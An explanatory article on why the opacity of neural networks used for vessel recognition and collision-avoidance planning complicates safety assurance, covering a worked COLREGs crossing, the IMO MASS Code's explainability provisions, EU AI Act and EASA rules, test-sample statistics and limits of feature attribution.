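# Deep learning in ship navigation: why its opacity hinders safety assurance

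## How ships avoid collisions, where neural networks are used, and what makes them opaque

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks on examples instead of writing rules for them. A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. The two main uses of deep learning in ship navigation are recognising other vessels in camera images and, in research so far, choosing manoeuvres that keep two ships apart. On most ships, the officer of the watch, the navigator in charge on the bridge, still does both jobs, sometimes with help from software. Autonomous ships leave more of this work to software. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can, to a varying degree, operate independently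 of human interaction. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) reports that the IMO adopted a non-mandatory safety code for these ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026.

Even engineers who have a trained network's inputs, outputs and every weight cannot read from them why it gave a particular output. This opacity is why people call neural networks black boxes. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, link it to scepticism among users and to the difficulty of justifying confidence in such models where safety depends on them. How much opacity matters depends first on which part of the ship's software uses the network.

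### From sensor to rudder

A collision-avoidance system is software that judges collision risk and proposes or carries out a manoeuvre. It works in successive stages, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods used at each stage.

Collision avoidance starts with sensors. Radar gives the distance and bearing of objects that reflect its radio waves. Through the automatic identification system (AIS), each ship broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio. AIS is cheap and works in fog, but crews can switch it off, and a false report looks like a true one. Ordinary and thermal cameras show what an object looks like, and may be the only sensors that reveal a small boat that carries no AIS and barely shows on radar.

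The next step is recognition, in which a detector takes in a camera image, draws a box around each ship and attaches a label and a confidence score. Most maritime detectors build on two families of neural network, YOLO and DETR, according to Liu and colleagues. *NavEYE* (2026), a research system for intelligent vessels, uses YOLO11n, a small general-purpose detector, trained further on pictures of ships. The detector supplies only the box. The software then uses geometry to match each box to a radar or AIS track by bearing and distance, which gives the ship in the picture a name, a course and a speed.

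The third link is predicting how ships will move. The simplest method projects each ship's path forward, assuming constant course and speed. Researchers have also trained networks on past AIS tracks to forecast turns and changes of speed.

The system must then choose a manoeuvre, using a component called the planner. Many planners contain no neural network. Some encode the collision rules as explicit conditions. Others rule out the combinations of course and speed that would lead to a collision and pick from the rest, or simulate a list of candidate manoeuvres and give each a hazard score. This is ordinary optimisation software, and an engineer can print the scores to see why one manoeuvre was chosen. Other planners use deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes, usually in simulation. Both kinds of planner send their choice to an autopilot,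 which typically uses a fixed formula to compute rudder commands from the heading error.

Recognition is the step where neural networks are established in commercial products. HiNAS Control, made by the HD Hyundai subsidiary Avikus, combines ordinary and infrared cameras with radar and AIS to recognise vessels and obstacles, and can control heading and engine speed directly. Avikus' product page, *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance*, states that a certified officer must still stay on the bridge. Avikus (2025) announced in June that DNV, a classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and certifies them), had certified the system's design for decision support, collision avoidance and navigation functions. The Maritime Executive's *SEA.AI and Anschütz to Fuse Machine Vision into Autonomics* carries an August 2026 announcement of a partnership to add machine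 vision to an existing commercial navigation suite.

Vendors disclose less about their planners. The Avikus page calls the whole system "AI-powered" and does not name the method that computes the avoidance route. The learned planners that have been described in detail are research projects. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested one on a 17-ton unmanned vessel and believed this to be the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of that size. A safety operator sat in the cabin, ready to take over. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the computer's chart, but the calculation included real ships, detected through AIS. The test vessel was far smaller than a merchant ship, and it would be wrong to assume that merchant ships already rely on neural networks to steer around each other. Networks still play a part in collision avoidance, however, because a planner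 of any kind can only avoid what the recognition link has found.

### A crossing, worked through

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles to its north-east (bearing 045°), is heading west at the same speed. Both are under engine power, and the weather is clear.

Two numbers sum up the danger. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the ships will reach if both keep course and speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Measure positions in miles east and north of own ship. The other ship lies at r = (2.83, 2.83). Her velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so relative to own ship she moves at v = (−12, −12), which is south-west at about 17 knots. After t hours the separation is the length of r + vt, and this is smallest when

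TCPA = −(r · v) / (v · v) = 67.9 / 288 = 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes.

Putting that time back into r + vt gives (0, 0), so the CPA is zero. Each ship will have travelled 2.83 miles to the same point. An officer with only a compass can reach the same conclusion, because the other ship stays on bearing 045° as it appears to grow.

The COLREGs, the 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea, set out what each ship must do in this situation. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the text in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*. Under Rule 7, a compass bearing that does not appreciably change counts as risk of collision. Which ship must act depends on the type of encounter, and this one is a crossing. The ships are not meeting head-on, since their courses lie at right angles. Rule 13, on overtaking, does not apply either, because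 it covers a ship coming up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam, and own ship is 45 degrees off the other's port bow. Under Rule 15, the ship that has the other on its starboard side, here own ship, must keep out of the way. It should also avoid crossing ahead of the other if circumstances allow, and under Rule 16 it should take early and substantial action. The other ship must at first keep its course and speed, but may act once it becomes apparent that own ship is not taking the required action.

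In this example, the resulting CPA shows whether a turn is "substantial". If own ship turns at once through an angle θ and holds her speed, the new CPA is 4 sin(θ/2) miles. A turn of 5 degrees gives about 320 metres, 30 degrees gives one mile, and 60 degrees gives two miles. The result is the same whether the turn is to port or to starboard. But a starboard turn takes own ship behind the other, while a port turn takes her across the other's bow, which she should avoid under Rule 15. A planner that ranked manoeuvres by CPA alone would rank them equally, and an officer who saw only a predicted CPA of one mile could not tell which reason, if any, lay behind the chosen manoeuvre.

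The collision-avoidance rules settle what to do when two ships meet, but Murray and colleagues point out that they are generally valid only for two at a time and rely on "good seamanship", which varies between crews. With a third ship and a breakwater, the rules' explicit conditions start to conflict or no longer cover the situation. Learned planners are supposed to handle these cases.

### What a network does with the same numbers

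The basic unit of a network, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results and a constant. In a common design, it then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an invented neuron has two inputs, the other ship's distance as a fraction of 10 miles, here 0.4, and the sine of its bearing from the bow, here 0.71. If the weights are −1.5 and 2 and the constant is 0.1, the neuron outputs −0.6 + 1.42 + 0.1 = 0.92. If the other ship were in the same position on the port side, the sine would be −0.71, the sum would be negative, and the neuron would output zero. It is easy to see that this neuron responds to ships that are close and to starboard.

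A working network has layers of such units, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In the planner that Cui and colleagues built, one branch takes in a short history of measurements and another a bird's-eye picture drawn from radar, AIS and the chart. The branches merge, and the last layer produces eighteen scores, one for each of eighteen heading changes spread evenly around the circle. If zᵢ is the score of heading i, its probability is

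pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

so that a higher score means a likelier choice. The calculation runs once a second. Before the scores become probabilities, a hand-written check strikes out every heading that would bring the boat into collision within a short horizon. The design is therefore a mixture. An engineer can say exactly why the check removed a heading, and cannot say why one of the surviving headings beat the rest.

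A network's weights start out essentially random and are set by training. For a detector, people supply images in which they have already marked the ships. A program measures how far the network's boxes are from the marked ones, works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. A planner has no marked answers, so it learns in a simulator instead. Cui and colleagues rewarded progress towards the destination and arrival, and penalised collisions, delay and coming too close to obstacles. The training program then gradually raised the probability of headings that had turned out better than expected. The reward they list for their own network has no term for the COLREGs, though they included one for a rival network used for comparison. The moving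 ships in their simulator followed fixed loops at constant speed and did not react to other vessels. If the finished network turns to starboard in the crossing above, it does so because similar turns earned reward among ships like those, and Rule 15 need not have influenced it.

Publishing the weights would let anyone repeat the calculation exactly, which is useful, but it would not explain why the network chose that heading. The invented neuron was readable because its inputs were a distance and a bearing. A neuron in the fifth layer takes in hundreds of values, each a mixture of earlier mixtures, and navigators have no words for them. Which neurons output zero also changes from one encounter to the next, so a weight that mattered for a ship on bearing 045° may have no effect for a ship elsewhere. The size of a single weight also means little by itself, because doubling the constant and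 every weight leading into a neuron of this type, then halving every weight leading out, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In a rule-based planner, by contrast, a reviewer can find the line someone wrote to test whether the other ship is to starboard.

This kind of opacity differs from commercial secrecy and from an officer's inability to read code. A company that keeps an optimisation planner secret can show the code to a classification society under a confidentiality agreement, and an engineer there could then trace any decision. Most ship's officers do not read code, so they can follow neither the planner nor a neural network, but training or a patient colleague can help them understand the planner. Neither disclosure nor training explains why a network made a particular decision. Anybody can download YOLO11n, with its more than two million weights, but nobody can trace its decisions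 as an engineer could trace the planner's.

### Transparency, explanation and faithfulness

Writers on autonomous ships use several terms, often interchangeably, for what opaque systems lack. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) treats explainable AI and automation transparency as the same thing, but the two are worth distinguishing.

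Transparency means showing an operator what a system perceives, predicts and plans to do. In the crossing, a screen that shows the other ship's track, a CPA of zero and a planned turn to 060° is transparent. An explanation gives the reason a system produced one output rather than another. The screen does not explain why the planned turn is to 060° rather than 330°, when both open the distance. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for people to follow its calculation. People cannot follow a neural network's calculation in this way, so engineers resort to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a trained model's output after the fact. Murray and colleagues mention heat maps that mark the parts of an image that most affected a detector's output.

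Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, regardless of how plausible it sounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is unusually easy to miss at sea because the COLREGs justify many turns to starboard. Almost any navigator would accept "gave way under Rule 15", even if the network turned the ship because the ship's destination lay to starboard. On the next voyage, with the destination to port, the network might not make the same turn.

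People also differ in what they want to know. *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2021), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, considers a single detection of another vessel. A developer needs the probability that the classification is right. An operator needs the ship's name, speed, heading and destination. A passenger may only need to know that the ferry has detected the vessel. Strictly speaking, none of this information explains why the system classified the vessel as it did, so some people who ask for explainable AI may want other information instead.

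### Four tasks that seem to need reasons

The case against opaque networks in navigation depends on what the people who deal with them need to know. Four of these people's tasks appear to require knowing the reasons for a network's outputs, but whether they do is an empirical question. If people can do a task just as well without knowing the reasons, opacity is no barrier to it.

Supervision is the most immediate. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, describe navigators moving from steering ships to supervising collision-avoidance systems, on board or from a centre ashore. In the crossing, such a navigator might see that eight minutes remain and the ship has not yet turned. The system may have failed to detect the other ship, it may have classed own ship as the one that stands on, or it may plan to turn in a minute's time.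 The navigator should wait only in the last case. A good display of detected ships and intended course would resolve most of this uncertainty without an explanation. Murray and colleagues warn that explanations an operator does not understand may compound the problem.

The authority that approves a system has difficulty judging how it will behave in encounters nobody tested. That authority is the Administration, meaning the government of the state whose flag the ship flies, or a classification society acting for it. Tests cover a finite number of situations, and Murray and colleagues argue that a trained model's behaviour is very uncertain where its training data were thin. An inspector who could read the reason for a correct turn could judge whether it would hold in the next case. Yet testers already judge planners on behaviour. *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System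 (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes how experienced mariners in Japan watch animations of simulated encounters, consult thirteen measures that include CPA and TCPA over time, and fail a planner that, for instance, tries to pass between two oncoming ships. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that a commercial system was tested in 55 benchmark encounters from DNV. Neither procedure depends on what is inside the planner. But the Japanese simulation assumes complete and accurate sensor data, so it doesn't test recognition, where the neural networks are mostly used.

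After a collision between crewed ships, an investigator can ask the officer why the ship did not turn. The answer may be mistaken or self-serving, but it gives the investigator a lead to follow. A neural network cannot be questioned this way. Zhang and colleagues argue that accountability suffers when users cannot explain an automated decision, especially where they remain responsible for it, and Rule 2 of the COLREGs does leave the owner, master and crew answerable for neglect. However, an investigator who has the network's weights and logged inputs can rerun the same minute with the other ship moved half a mile and see whether the output changes, which is impossible with an officer.

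Opacity also makes faults harder to correct. A programmer can fix a rule-based planner by finding the faulty condition and rewriting it, but a neural network has no such condition to rewrite. The usual remedy is to retrain the network with more or different examples, which changes weights throughout and may disrupt behaviour that was sound before. Murray and colleagues list understanding these changes among the open challenges for approval. Engineers can still diagnose some faults without reading the weights, as the trial on the 17-ton boat shows. One version of the network, trained without random variation in currents, sensor readings and commands, steered a jittery, oscillating course at sea, while the version trained with that variation steered smoothly. Cui and colleagues compared the tracks and concluded that the first version was fitted too closely to the idealised simulator.

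## What the rules for ships and aircraft require to be explained

The MASS Code has one paragraph on explainability, 10.4, and does not define the word. How much a shipowner must be able to explain depends on how the Administration interprets that paragraph and those on supervision, record-keeping and audit.

IMO (2026) adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to give effect to it on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, where the Administration considers existing instruments impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. The COLREGs still apply. According to the preamble, more automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS, but the Code defines "autonomous" broadly. The term covers equipment that determines control actions without human intervention, and "control action" includes gathering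 and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. A network that identifies vessels in camera images could therefore count as autonomous even though an officer still chooses the course.

### What operators, auditors and investigators should receive

Under paragraph 8.7.1, the crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", verify the system's decisions "as appropriate", and intervene. Under the matching software design principles in paragraph 10.7, operators should get accurate, timely and unambiguous information, indicators of task status that let them check the system's behaviour at any time, and the means to take over quickly enough to keep the risk low. A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation.

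An operator can do most of this without knowing a network's reasons. In the earlier crossing, an officer who sees a planned turn to 060° can read it as a course and verify that it increases the CPA and takes own ship behind the other vessel. Missed vessels are harder to deal with. If the detector overlooks a small boat, the screen shows no output to interpret and no decision to verify, so a reason for every output would not help, and the officer has to find the boat on radar or by eye.

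The chapter on alerts comes closest to explicitly requiring reasons. When an audible alert sounds, the display should present, on request, at least its cause. This is easy for a CPA alarm because a programmer set the limit, and the software can report that the predicted distance fell below it. If a neural network raises the alarm, the immediate cause is that a score crossed a threshold, and nobody can explain why the network produced that score.

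Under paragraph 9.10, logged data should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decision-making processes where applicable. The data should be stored for at least 30 days and be available on request to the Administration and accident investigators. Such a record could list each condition that a rule-based planner tested and the result. A neural network's record would be complete if it contained the inputs, weights and output, but it would not explain why the network produced that output.

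The log may also be less complete than it sounds. The paragraph mentions neither weights nor camera images, and "appropriate detail" could be read to include or exclude either. If a company retrains its network within the month and discards the old weights, nobody can repeat the logged decision. Software updates that may affect "compatibility, security and stability" can require an additional survey of the ship. Retraining probably counts as such an update, although a retrained network can steer differently while remaining stable and compatible.

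Under paragraph 9.13, which is a single sentence, designers should maintain transparency in a system's operations and decision-making. Under paragraph 10.5, software should be auditable, and traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. An auditor should therefore be able to find out who is responsible for the software, which is different from finding out the reason for a particular turn.

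### Two readings of "explainable"

The two sentences of paragraph 10.4 are in tension. The first calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" from the start of its use to the end, and extends this to "all decision-making processes". The second gives the purpose, which is for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with the help of auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

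On a strict reading, the first sentence requires that somebody be able to give a reason for each output. The word "all" supports this reading, and so does paragraph 9.13. That paragraph already provides for transparency in decision-making, so "explainable" should add something to that.

Read strictly, paragraph 10.4 would place a heavy burden on a company using a learned planner. At one choice a second, the planner from Cui and colleagues makes 86,400 choices a day and about 2.6 million over the minimum life of the log, so only software could supply a reason for each. The company would have to replace the network with an interpretable model, which would remove deep learning from the planner, or run a post hoc explanation method beside it. However, the paragraph does not require explanations to be faithful, that is, to give the network's actual reasons. A program could print "gave way under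 Rule 15" after every turn to starboard, and an inspector would have no basis in the text for objecting that the network had turned for some other cause.

A loose reader starts from the second sentence and concludes that a well-documented design is enough. The company would describe the network's structure, the origin of its training data, the training procedure and the tests, and would teach operators what the system can and cannot do. A neural network could then pass on the same terms as any other software, even though excellent documents might still leave everyone unable to say why it planned a course of 060° and not 050°.

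The loose reading fits the text better. Everything listed in the second sentence concerns the system as a whole rather than a single output. The argument from paragraph 9.13 is weak because the Code often repeats principles. Reliability, robustness and security each appear among the principles for system design in chapter 9 and again among those for software in chapter 10. The drafters also made the Code "technology neutral" and gave it the objective of avoiding unintended barriers to novel technology. A duty to give reasons for every output would be a barrier to most uses of deep learning, so the drafters would probably have stated it explicitly if they had intended it.

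The approval process points the same way. Annex 1 contains a table of the documents an applicant submits at each stage:

- design documents and drawings
- risk assessments
- a summary of how people and machines divide the tasks
- the approval basis, with a register of actions
- an analysis of departures from existing rules
- a plan for verification and validation, followed by test reports

None of these is an account of why the software produces particular outputs. The verification plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, and full-scale trials should follow any simulation, so the evidence is mainly about behaviour. Annex 1 recommends "a high degree of transparency" during testing, meaning openness between the applicant and the Administration. For the software principles in chapter 10, the Code refers to existing standards on software quality, functional safety and cyber risk.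 None of these standards is specific to machine learning, although DNV has its own recommended practice for systems that use AI.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* gives some support to a strict reading of paragraph 10.4. It describes the first two parts of the Code as prescriptive and only the third as goal-based. Paragraph 10.4 is in the second part, whose principles apply in every case, whereas an Administration can agree to waive chapters of the third. But a prescriptive rule needs a test that a surveyor can apply, and 10.4 has none, so it is still imprecise.

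Even on a strict reading, paragraph 10.4 may not cover the neural networks ships actually use. The Code's definition of "control action" lists the analysis of information and decision-making separately. If "decision-making processes" in paragraph 10.4 is meant as narrowly, it covers the planner but not the detector, which is where neural networks are established in commercial products. The paragraph's opening words about software in general might still cover the detector. Under the chapter on navigation, an autonomous navigation system should also make the information it obtains, and all its analysis, accessible "as necessary". That would include a detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores, which show what the detector found but not why.

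For learned planners, the same chapter may matter more than paragraph 10.4. It says that any action to avoid a collision should rest on an assessment of the risk and of the action needed to avoid it. A planner that simulates candidate manoeuvres and gives each a hazard score makes this assessment. The hand-written collision check in the planner from Cui and colleagues does too, but nobody can identify where the network assesses the risk of the headings that pass the check. A company could argue that the check is enough, or add a separate risk calculation. Either way, the argument would be about how the planner reaches its choice, which the network's opacity makes hard to explain.

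These provisions leave the Administration wide discretion. The Code uses "should" almost throughout, and an Administration may request documents beyond those in the table. Two flag states could therefore read paragraph 10.4 differently and both act properly. Shipowners would notice the difference when changing flag, because the safety certificate lapses and the new Administration should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. The new Administration might require a learned planner to produce reasons even if the previous one accepted it on its documentation.

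### The road to a mandatory code

The Code is voluntary for now, but IMO wrote it to ease a later move to a mandatory code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, work on the mandatory version will begin in 2028 and draw on the voluntary text and the experience of states that use it. IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032, together with a new chapter of SOLAS.

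Those dates may slip. According to IMO, several delegations at the May session called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it.

Before then, governments and industry are to report how the voluntary Code works in practice, during an "experience-building phase". In May the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for this phase. The committee's next meeting will run from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of early December it has settled nothing further. The draft task list for that meeting includes a reporting template with defined data fields. If the template has a field for what operators could not understand, or for what an Administration accepted as an explanation,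 the drafters of the mandatory code will have evidence on how to word paragraph 10.4. Without such a field, they may only change "should" to "shall", which would make a sentence with two meanings legally binding.

Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction to the Code, but the committee deferred them to this phase. IMO therefore finished the present text before working out in detail what a person supervising such a system needs from it.

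### How European Union law reaches ship equipment

The EU's AI Act is binding and regulates "high-risk" AI, but its requirements for such systems do not apply directly to ship equipment. Article 13 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the people overseeing the system to be able to interpret its output correctly. These duties resemble paragraph 8.7.1 of the MASS Code, which uses "should" instead of "must".

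The reason lies in an annex that sorts product laws into two groups. Manufacturers of products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B contains transport laws, including the Marine Equipment Directive of 2014. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, for high-risk systems in Section B products, the current Article 2(2) applies only Article 6(1), the new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112, which leaves out Articles 13 and 14.

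One of the listed provisions, Article 105, concerns ships. In the 2024 text, it adds a paragraph to the Marine Equipment Directive. That paragraph requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it works on standards for marine equipment containing AI safety components. The duty to consider transparency therefore falls on the Commission, not on the company that builds the collision-avoidance system.

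The directive covers equipment on EU-flagged ships, such as radar, AIS and autopilots, that needs a flag state's approval under binding international instruments. A manufacturer has an independent body assess the product and then fixes a ship's-wheel mark to it. The standards for that assessment come mainly from IMO and international standards bodies. The Commission can write its own only in exceptional cases, for instance where no international standard exists and there is a serious threat to safety.

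An autonomous navigation system as such would seem to fall outside the directive until the mandatory MASS Code takes effect, in 2032 at the earliest, because a voluntary code does not make approval compulsory. The same holds for a camera system that recognises vessels, if no binding instrument requires its approval. Such systems would then also fall outside the Act's high-risk category for regulated products, and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic but not for shipping. The EU's transparency rules would therefore not apply to the ship equipment most likely to contain a neural network, unless the network is part of a product the directive already covers.

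The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, leave this arrangement in place. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They are best known for delaying when the rules apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the separate list of uses and 2 August 2028 for Section A products. The rules will not start to apply to marine equipment on either date, because that requires standards under the equipment's own directive.

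The Act also shows how legislators write when they want individual decisions explained. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems on the separate list contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The right does not extend to ships, but the article specifies who may ask for an explanation, who must give it, and that it must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Paragraph 10.4 of the MASS Code specifies none of this, which is one more reason to doubt that its drafters had individual outputs in mind.

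### How aviation divides explanations by audience

Aviation law is also in Section B, and Article 108 of the AI Act does for aircraft roughly what Article 105 does for marine equipment. The results differ because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts detailed technical rules itself and does not have to wait for an international body to agree on them. Its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

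The proposal is not yet law. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of the rulemaking task, with three months for public comment. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. The framework's elements include explainability, technical robustness and human oversight. EASA would class systems by their level of authority, and set the level of assurance by that authority and the effect on safety. A system that only advises a pilot would face lighter demands than one that acts.

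The thinking behind the proposal is clearer in EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning, a non-binding concept paper from 2024. EASA treats explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who need explanations during development and after operations, from pilots and air traffic controllers, who need them while they work. An applicant has to establish who needs an explanation and why before choosing how to provide it.

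Applying this to the crossing would split paragraph 10.4 into several smaller duties. The officer of the watch would need to learn, within seconds, that the ship is about to turn to 060° to pass behind the vessel on the starboard bow, and how confident the system is that it has identified that vessel correctly. The authority would need evidence from many encounters of what makes the planner turn. An investigator would need enough recorded data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, a more definite purpose than that of the "complete record" in the MASS Code. No single document could serve all three. A heat map over the camera image might help the engineer but would probably distract the officer.

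EASA's guidance also shows what is missing from the loose reading of the MASS Code. The guidance separates explainability from "learning assurance", which means evidence that developers chose the data and carried out the training properly. Most of the items in the second sentence of paragraph 10.4, such as data sources, design procedures and documentation, would count as learning assurance. In EASA's terms, a shipping company that supplied only those documents would have shown how it made the network without explaining any of its results.

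The guidance also goes beyond the strict reading in that applicants should ensure that explanations given to users are valid. This is close to a faithfulness requirement, which the program that always cites Rule 15 would fail. Applicants should also have the system monitor whether its inputs stay inside its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. Under the MASS Code, a system should similarly be able to detect whether it is operating within that domain, but this provision is in the chapter on operations rather than with explainability.

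EASA is still revising its categories. In slides from November 2025, it moved an objective on users' interaction with AI into the explainability group, and moved overreliance, where people trust a system too much, to the part on human factors. Treating explainability and overreliance separately carries some risk, because a fluent explanation on a bridge or in a cockpit may itself lead people to overrely on a system.

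## What mathematics shows about explaining, verifying and testing a network

Neither the MASS Code nor EASA's guidance specifies how much evidence about a network is enough, and part of that question is mathematical. An authority can count the encounters a system handles without failing, ask for the reasons behind individual outputs, or ask for a proof that covers a whole range of inputs. Each kind of evidence has limits that apply to any ship or vendor.

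### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in a fraction p of encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a spotless record less than 5% of the time, so the limit lies where

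(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

To show at 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 encounters with no failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 474,000. A ship that met 20 others a day (an invented figure) would need 41 years to collect 300,000 encounters. By the same rule, a perfect score in 55 encounters, the size of the DNV benchmark set mentioned earlier, would show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Even that would hold only if the 55 were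 a random sample of real traffic, which they are not, because benchmark encounters are deliberately chosen.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the system is safe, which nobody can calculate without some estimate of p from before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, compare the rule with Bayesian methods, which combine such an estimate with the test record. They warn that starting estimates meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. One common choice gives about 3/n, the same as the rule, while another gives about 1.9/n. They prefer estimates based on existing knowledge, but a vendor and a sceptical inspector may disagree about what is known.

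According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Encounters at sea are often not independent, because a fog bank or salt on a camera lens can affect every encounter in an evening. If encounters came in batches of 100 that succeeded or failed together, 300,000 encounters would count as 3,000, and the bound would rise to 1 in 1,000.

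The test traffic also has to resemble the traffic the ship will meet. Suppose that 1% of the 300,000 encounters involved small boats without AIS. The tester then has 3,000 failure-free encounters with such boats and can claim only that the failure rate for them is below 1 in 1,000. If the ship moves to a coast where these boats make up half the traffic, its overall failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000, and the original test would not have revealed this.

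A constant failure probability also requires the software to stay unchanged, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero whenever a company retrains a network. In principle, the same applies to any change to a rule-based planner, but an engineer may be able to show that an edited condition affects only overtaking, and keep the test results for crossings. Nobody can make that argument from a network's weights. Opacity therefore increases the amount of testing needed, even though testers never need to look inside the system.

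Simulators can run 300,000 encounters quickly, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

### What feature attribution can tell a user

Counting the encounters a network handled correctly does not reveal why it made the right turns. Feature attribution is a common attempt to explain this by giving each input a number for its share in an output. One well-known way to compute these shares is a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members.

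Take a network with m inputs, and let v(S) be its output when it has only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. In words, reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when j appears, and average over all the orders in which the inputs could appear. A network cannot run with an input missing, so the method fills the gap with values from a baseline, such as a sample of past encounters.

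Suppose a network that plans turns has two inputs, the range to the other ship and the bearing drift, which is how fast that ship's compass bearing is changing. The network recommends no turn with neither input, 10° with range alone, 4° with bearing drift alone and 30° with both. Range adds 10° if it comes first and 30 − 4 = 26° if it comes after bearing drift, for an average of 18°. Bearing drift adds 4° if it comes first and 30 − 10 = 20° if it comes second, for an average of 12°. These averages are the two inputs' shares of the recommended turn, and they add up to 30°.

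Without bearing drift, the ship would turn 10°, though an officer might conclude from the shares that it would still turn 18°. That conclusion would be right for a purely additive model, which always adds 18° for this range and 12° for this bearing drift, and that model gets exactly the same shares.

| | Network | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn with neither input | 0° | 0° |
| Turn with range alone | 10° | 18° |
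| Turn with bearing drift alone | 4° | 12° |
| Turn with both | 30° | 30° |
| Share of range | 18° | 18° |
| Share of bearing drift | 12° | 12° |

In the earlier crossing example, a turn of 18° gives a CPA of about 1,160 metres and a turn of 10° only about 650 metres, so the mistake would matter if the bearing data failed. It arises because 16° of the network's 30° turn (30 − 10 − 4) appears only when range and bearing drift are both present. Shapley's formula splits this 16° equally between the two inputs, and nobody can recover it from the shares. A different method could report the 16° separately, but a planner with ten inputs has 1,023 single and joint effects, far too many for an officer to read.

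Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, is complete and linear. So is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. Researchers have tried methods of this kind on networks that steer ships.

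Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only the shares can tell how the output would respond if one input moved within a distance δ of its present value, for instance whether the turn grows or shrinks as the other ship gets closer. They assumed that the input can vary continuously over an interval somewhat wider than δ on each side, and that the baseline includes values in the outer part of that interval. They also assumed that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with bent lines made of two straight pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

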